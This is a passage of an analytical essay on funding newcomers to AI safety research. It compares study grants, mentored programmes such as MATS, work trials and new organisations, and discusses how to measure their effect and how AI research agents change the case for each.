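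Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen at the Mercatus Center in Virginia, is even harder to assess. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants*, applicants submit a short application, and Cowen consults informal advisers before making the decision himself. The programme demands little of winners afterwards. *The full atlas*, an unofficial directory by Emergent Atlas, lists 1,082 winners, some of whom were teenagers when they won, but not the applicants Cowen rejected.

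Cowen told the American Economic Association that he hears of projects almost every day, usually from previous winners. This may be an excellent way to find talent, but it makes the three explanations hard to separate. A winner joins a network of ambitious people who were probably going to do well, gets money, and can then recommend friends for the next round.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 AI safety training programmes, found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. The programmes that discussed what participants would have done without the programme relied on asking them. The audit puts total spending on such programmes at $70 million or more.

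### The comparison the Long-Term Future Fund could have made

In July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it was short of donations. Its managers had judged both these applicants and the ones it paid worth funding. The fund could have better estimated how much its grants had helped by asking both groups two or three years later what they were doing.

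The result would have needed careful interpretation because funded applicants had higher scores and might have done better even without the money. The fairest comparison would be between applicants just above and just below the hold line, but there are fewer of them. Bergal and colleagues also expected to make several of the held grants once fundraising was over, and other held applicants may have found money elsewhere. Both groups would have faced a delay rather than a refusal.

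The main difficulty would have been collecting enough applicants. The fund made about 22 grants a month in the year to March 2023. At that rate, 40% is about nine a month, so it would have taken nearly six months to collect 50 held applicants, even if every grant had gone to an individual.

Suppose the fund did find 50 people in each group, and that 40% of those it paid and 30% of the others were working in AI safety three years later. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

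√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points

The observed difference of 10 points is therefore about one standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it. The table shows how this changes for larger groups with the same success rates.

| People in each group | Standard error | 95% range for the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5 points | −9 to +29 points |
| 100 | 6.7 points | −3 to +23 points |
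| 200 | 4.7 points | +1 to +19 points |
| 400 | 3.4 points | +3 to +17 points |

With 50 people in each group, the result would be compatible both with a grant that slightly lowers people's chances and with one that brings in an extra entrant for about $120,000 in stipends. The fund would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point effect by the usual statistical standard. That is 720 people in total, nearly as many as the number of grants the fund made in its lifetime.

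Money from other sources makes the grant's effect harder to detect. If half of the held applicants eventually got an equivalent grant, a true effect of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 5, and the fund would need nearly 1,500 people in each group.

A small comparison could still have detected a large effect. With 50 people in each group, the fund would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 58%, and the effect on new businesses in Nigeria was bigger than that. If study grants are as decisive for beginners as their supporters sometimes suggest, 100 people might be enough to show it, and finding no clear difference would make the strongest claims hard to believe.

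The fund could have added applicants who scored between its old and new bars and applied just before or just after it raised the bar in November 2022. If the fund made about 200 grants in 2022 before the change, about 56 of them (28%) would have missed the new bar. But FTX collapsed that same month and ChatGPT appeared a few weeks later, so people who applied in December faced a different job market as well as a different bar.

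A current funder can get cleaner evidence of a grant's effect with a lottery. Managers would still approve the clearly strong applicants and reject the clearly weak ones, then draw lots among borderline applicants when there is not enough money for all of them. This should lower the quality of grants only slightly, since the old fund's managers thought that grants close to the bar were much alike. Several funders would need to pool their results for a few years to get a large enough sample, and they would have to share lists so that a person who lost one draw was not funded by another fund.

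A lottery measures the combined effect of the money and of being chosen. To separate the two, the funders could ask experts to grade winners' and losers' later work with names and funding histories removed, and record how often each person applied for jobs and further grants. They could also tell a random half of the losers how close they had come, which would cost almost nothing. Bol and colleagues suggested giving unsuccessful applicants this information so that they would not give up too soon. If the losers who received it applied again more often and ended up in the field more often, the funders could achieve some of what looks like the effect of a stipend by giving applicants this information.

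## When a mentored programme, a job or a new organisation is the better use of the money

The money for a six-month grant could instead pay for most of a place in a mentored programme, a few short trials at existing organisations or the first months of a new organisation. No study compares how these options affect a beginner's chances, so a funder has to choose based on cost, the help each provides and who can get in.

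In a fundraising appeal for 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The table compares that with a typical six-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

| | Six-month independent grant | Place at MATS, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | about $30,000 | about $40,800 |
| Length | 6 months | 12 weeks |
| Cost per month | $5,000 | about $14,700 |
| Supervision | None, unless the recipient finds a mentor | A mentor and a research manager |
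| What an observer learns | Whether the person can choose and finish work alone | How the person works with others, compared with other fellows |
| Who misses out | People who need guidance or colleagues | About 94% of applicants, and many who cannot move |

According to MATS, fellows that summer each received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 budget for computing power. If a fellow spends the whole computing budget, about $13,800 of the total cost remains for housing, meals, travel and staff. The total probably leaves out most of the cost of mentors' time, since organisations such as Anthropic and Redwood Research already pay their salaries.

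On these figures, a MATS place is better value if it raises a person's chances by more than 1.36 times as much as a grant would. That seems plausible for someone who needs supervision, but MATS's results cannot confirm it. According to its latest totals, MATS has trained more than 500 researchers. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field.

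MATS participants were already strong when they arrived. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 got offers, about one in 17. Each additional entrant to the field costs about $102,000 if half of the successful alumni would have entered it anyway, and about $408,000 if seven-eighths would have.

Kairos, a small organisation that trains newcomers, designed its programmes to take many people at little cost per extra participant. One of them is SPAR, in which people do part-time research under a mentor, usually remotely. Kairos expected SPAR to take well over 500 people in a single round in 2026. A quick look back found about 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of Kairos's programmes. That is probably a small share of everyone who took part, but many participants were students who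 still had degrees to finish. SPAR also selects its participants, so some of the 80 would have found those jobs without it.

### The case against working alone

Thomas Larsen urged Joseph Bloom to apply for jobs before relying on a grant, reasoning that people generally get more done in an organisation. A beginner working alone can spend two days on a question that a colleague could answer in five minutes.

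Working alone also makes it harder to get a job afterwards, because after six months a beginner may have good results but nobody who saw how they got them. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who would need little supervision. Interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a researcher they knew who had worked with them. One complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". They learned less from interviews, credentials and even publications.

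MATS has an interest in this conclusion, but its alumni gave similar answers. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A study grant can help people build skills and, to some extent, a CV, but connections and references have to come from other people. The alumni who replied were probably the more successful and engaged ones, so the survey provides little evidence about fellows who gained nothing.

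### The case for it

Most applicants cannot choose a programme, because no programme will take them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what the field has published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It adds that many take fewer people than they have room for, and that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. The programmes must therefore reject many people who would have done well.

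MATS's scoring can put career changers at a disadvantage. For its largest track, experimental research, language models graded applicants on research skills (half the score), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). MATS then multiplied the research mark by 0.6 if the person's experience was far from the mentors' work. With that penalty, a physicist who got 80 out of 100 on everything would drop to 64 overall. Someone with directly relevant experience and the same other marks would get 64 with a research mark of only 48. This is reasonable for a 12-week programme with no time to teach the basics, but a study grant can give career changers time to learn them.

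Another 63 people reached the MATS waiting list for summer 2026. At least one mentor or team had ranked each of them, so a funder could learn more from that list than from most application forms. Giving all 63 a typical six-month grant would cost about $1.9 million. Some of the mentors might agree to a short call every week or two. MATS would need the applicants' permission to share their names.

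Some people, such as parents and carers, cannot move for a mentored programme even if they are offered a place, and a grant lets them stay where they are. MATS ran its autumn 2026 programme for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and considered remote places only case by case, for exceptional candidates. It paid $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, which is comfortable for a single person but may not cover a family's rent at home.

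Applying also takes unpaid time. MATS advertised its autumn application as one to two hours' work, but later stages can add many more. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an applicant who spent 22 hours on an earlier round, including 13 on applications to particular mentors and three on a work test, and got no offer.

Programmes are also a poor fit for ideas that no mentor shares. In the last stage of MATS admissions, applicants approach particular mentors or teams, who rank the people they want. Someone with an unusual idea has to work on something else or hope that a mentor takes an interest. Most beginners' unusual ideas will not work, so this filter prevents a lot of wasted effort, but it would also remove the occasional good idea. A fund can pay for a cheap first test of such an idea without anybody supervising it for three months.

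Finally, a supervised project may not show whether someone can work independently, which is what an employer most wants to know. Some of Teichman's interviewees said three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. A grant recipient who has finished a project alone has shown some independence.

### Using grants before and after a programme

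A grant and a programme often help the same person at different times. Jay Bailey's months of study helped him get into MATS. Bloom had a stronger start, but he also joined MATS after his 2023 grant, under Neel Nanda, according to MATS. The grant let him build up his own work, and the programme gave him a supervisor and contacts.

A grant before a programme can be very small. Bergal and colleagues list $2,500 for Josiah Lopez-Wild to buy a computer, partly for a summer research fellowship. Grants after a programme tend to be larger because they cover living costs. Jacques Thibodeau got $22,000 for three months to continue a project from AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. In the same report, Caleb Parikh wrote that MATS had fewer natural routes into a supervised job than an internship at an organisation, and that many fellows had gone on to grants from the fund or continued with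 their mentors.

Getting funding after a mentored programme seems to have been common. In the MATS alumni survey, 33 of the 43 respondents from the fourth to sixth cohorts had received funding after the programme, compared with 16 of the 63 from the seventh and eighth. The later cohorts had less time to get funding, so the drop does not show that grants have become less important.

When several funders support one person, each can report a low cost per researcher by counting only its own spending. Suppose someone gets a $30,000 study grant, a $40,800 place at MATS and another $30,000 to continue their project. The total is $100,800, but each funder can report a new researcher for $40,800 or less. Holton made a related point in a 2024 forum comment. Many people do both AI Safety Camp and MATS, one after the other, so a funder cannot simply compare their costs per researcher and fund the cheaper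 one.

A grant to continue is most useful when the work is meant for something specific, such as a paper, a job application or a team that wants the result. Otherwise, the recipient may just move from programme to programme. Christopher Clay looked up 647 current participants and alumni of nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 11% had done another fellowship afterwards. He thought this was inefficient, but a reader replied that some people need six months rather than three to change careers, which is also plausible.

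A funder can also pay for a trial at an organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Julia Karbing $60,000 for paid internships in which Oxford students tried supervised AI safety research. Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. At $5,000 a trial, $30,000 would pay for six people. But each trial takes a senior colleague's time, so a trial makes sense only if the organisation has a post to fill.

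### Paying for organisations instead

When the Transformative AI Fund began, EA Funds argued against putting much more money into training. It wrote that the field has many ways to find and develop people, including courses, fellowships and upskilling grants, but far fewer ways to start organisations. It cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If so, the field will run short of good ways to spend money, and organisations take time to build.

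EA Funds also argues that funders can affect how many people try to start an organisation. Most potential founders weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and whether a pilot happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000. Many large funders do not make grants that small.

Funding a new organisation could be worth the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose $150,000 starts an organisation that has a one-in-five chance of surviving and would employ ten people if it did. The expected result is two posts, at $75,000 each. The same money would pay for five six-month grants. If each grant raises the recipient's chance of entering the field by 10 percentage points, the expected result is half an additional researcher, or $300,000 per researcher. However, someone still has to fund the salaries for the posts, and the posts add little if the people who fill them would otherwise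 have done equally useful work elsewhere.

Parikh mentioned the growth of career-transition programmes elsewhere when EA Funds closed the old fund, and that growth supports this shift. But other funders don't cover everyone. BlueDot's ban on part-time jobs, for example, rules out a parent who has to keep working and can study only two days a week.

Job figures also suggest that the field is training people faster than it can employ them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that over a thousand people were working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2025. If only 2,000 fellows finished and 80% of them stayed, the field would need jobs for 1,600 people from a single year.

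Clay found that about 80% of the alumni he could trace were still in AI safety, close to MATS's own figure. He estimated that another 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. But he worked quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. His sample covers late-stage programmes, so the share who stay in AI safety is probably lower for shorter or remote ones. Some fellows also attend two programmes or already have a job, so fewer people are competing for posts than the totals suggest.

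More organisations would create more jobs, but the people in them would need supervision from senior researchers, whom existing organisations already lack. A founder who leaves one of those organisations may only move the shortage from one place to another. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving thinks leaving can still be worthwhile. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she argues that many people whom organisations such as Apollo Research and METR are only just hiring would achieve more by founding or joining groups that build up the field. She cites, among other evidence, surveys in which people now working on AI risk credited earlier efforts of this kind.

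It is less clear that founders are scarce. Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives researchers too much status compared with founders, which drives potential founders away. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, as a founder himself, and less evidence than he would have liked. One reader agreed that many more people should start organisations but thought the arguments weak, and pointed out that the field's most prominent founders include those of OpenAI and Anthropic. On that view, a new organisation can do far more harm than a failed study grant. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and suggested that there might be enough of them but too little support.

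That support is growing. Several incubators now help founders in AI safety, and MATS added a track for them in autumn 2026. Research training also leads to new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a former grant recipient, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". A funder who stopped supporting newcomers in order to support founders could end up with fewer founders a few years later.

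The same person is also rarely suited to both a study grant and a grant to start an organisation. Few people who need six months to learn machine learning are ready to run an organisation, and a senior engineer with a plan and a co-founder does not need a study grant. The choice is therefore usually easy for an individual applicant, and the case for moving money towards organisations is strongest when a fund is deciding how to divide its budget.

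### What AI research agents change

AI systems now do much of the work that newcomers used to learn on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

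AI agents will probably be much better by the time a new grant recipient finishes studying. METR, which tests what AI models can do, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than triples during a six-month grant.

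AI agents threaten one of the better ways into the field, which is to take on engineering tasks for a more experienced researcher. Bailey became useful to Bloom this way, but a researcher in Bloom's position could now give many of those tasks to an agent, which needs less of their time than a beginner does. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected people who can create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. They expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years.

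Field-builders disagree about what this means for newcomers. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one person said they would already put less effort into the earliest stages of training. They expected AI to outperform the top human experts by about 2028. If they are right, someone who starts in 2027 and needs two years to become productive will arrive too late to do much research.

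Another participant replied that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes through their research, so the argument does not apply to most of them. The participant added that even in research, newcomers no longer need five years' experience to contribute, because AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge. This would make bright beginners more valuable, since they can do useful work sooner.

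The reply is more convincing for people who already have good judgement from another field. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. A security engineer who understands how attackers behave can use an agent to make up for weak machine learning skills, but a student who lacks both can't easily tell when the agent is wrong.

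Relying on agents can also stop a beginner from acquiring that judgement. *The machines are fine*, an essay about astrophysics, compares two students after their first year. Alice did the work herself and can now look at a plot and sense when something is wrong. Bob had an agent do it and has a finished product, but without the agent he can do no more than when he started. A study grant that leaves someone in Bob's position has achieved very little, even if the output looks good.

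A stipend with nothing for AI tools puts an independent researcher at a greater disadvantage now than it did in 2022. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a typical $30,000 grant would last less than 13 days, and MATS's $8,000 a month for computing would last just over three days. Independent researchers do not need to use as much AI as OpenAI's do.

AI weakens the case for paying beginners to spend six months on courses and replications. It better supports shorter grants that start with a real question, and funding for people with knowledge that models and existing researchers lack. The arguments on both sides rely on forecasts, and nobody has yet compared newcomers who started in 2026 with those who started in 2022.

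### Which applicant suits which support

| Applicant | Best first option |
|---|---|
| Student who is curious but has done no research | A part-time programme such as SPAR, or a few hundred dollars for a course |
| Engineer or scientist with strong skills but little knowledge of AI safety | A study grant of two or three months that ends in a small project, then applications to programmes and jobs |
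| Person with some good results who could work under supervision | Job and programme applications first, with a grant if they fail or while the person waits |
| Person on a programme's waiting list | A six-month grant, with occasional calls from the mentor who ranked them |
| Strong applicant who cannot move or work full time | A part-time or remote grant, with money for a mentor and for AI tools |
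| Person with an unusual idea that no mentor shares | A small grant for the first test, and a larger one only if the results are interesting |
| Programme graduate with unfinished work | Three to six months' funding tied to a paper, a job search or a team that wants the result |
| Experienced person with a plan for an organisation | $25,000 or more for a pilot, from a fund that backs new organisations |
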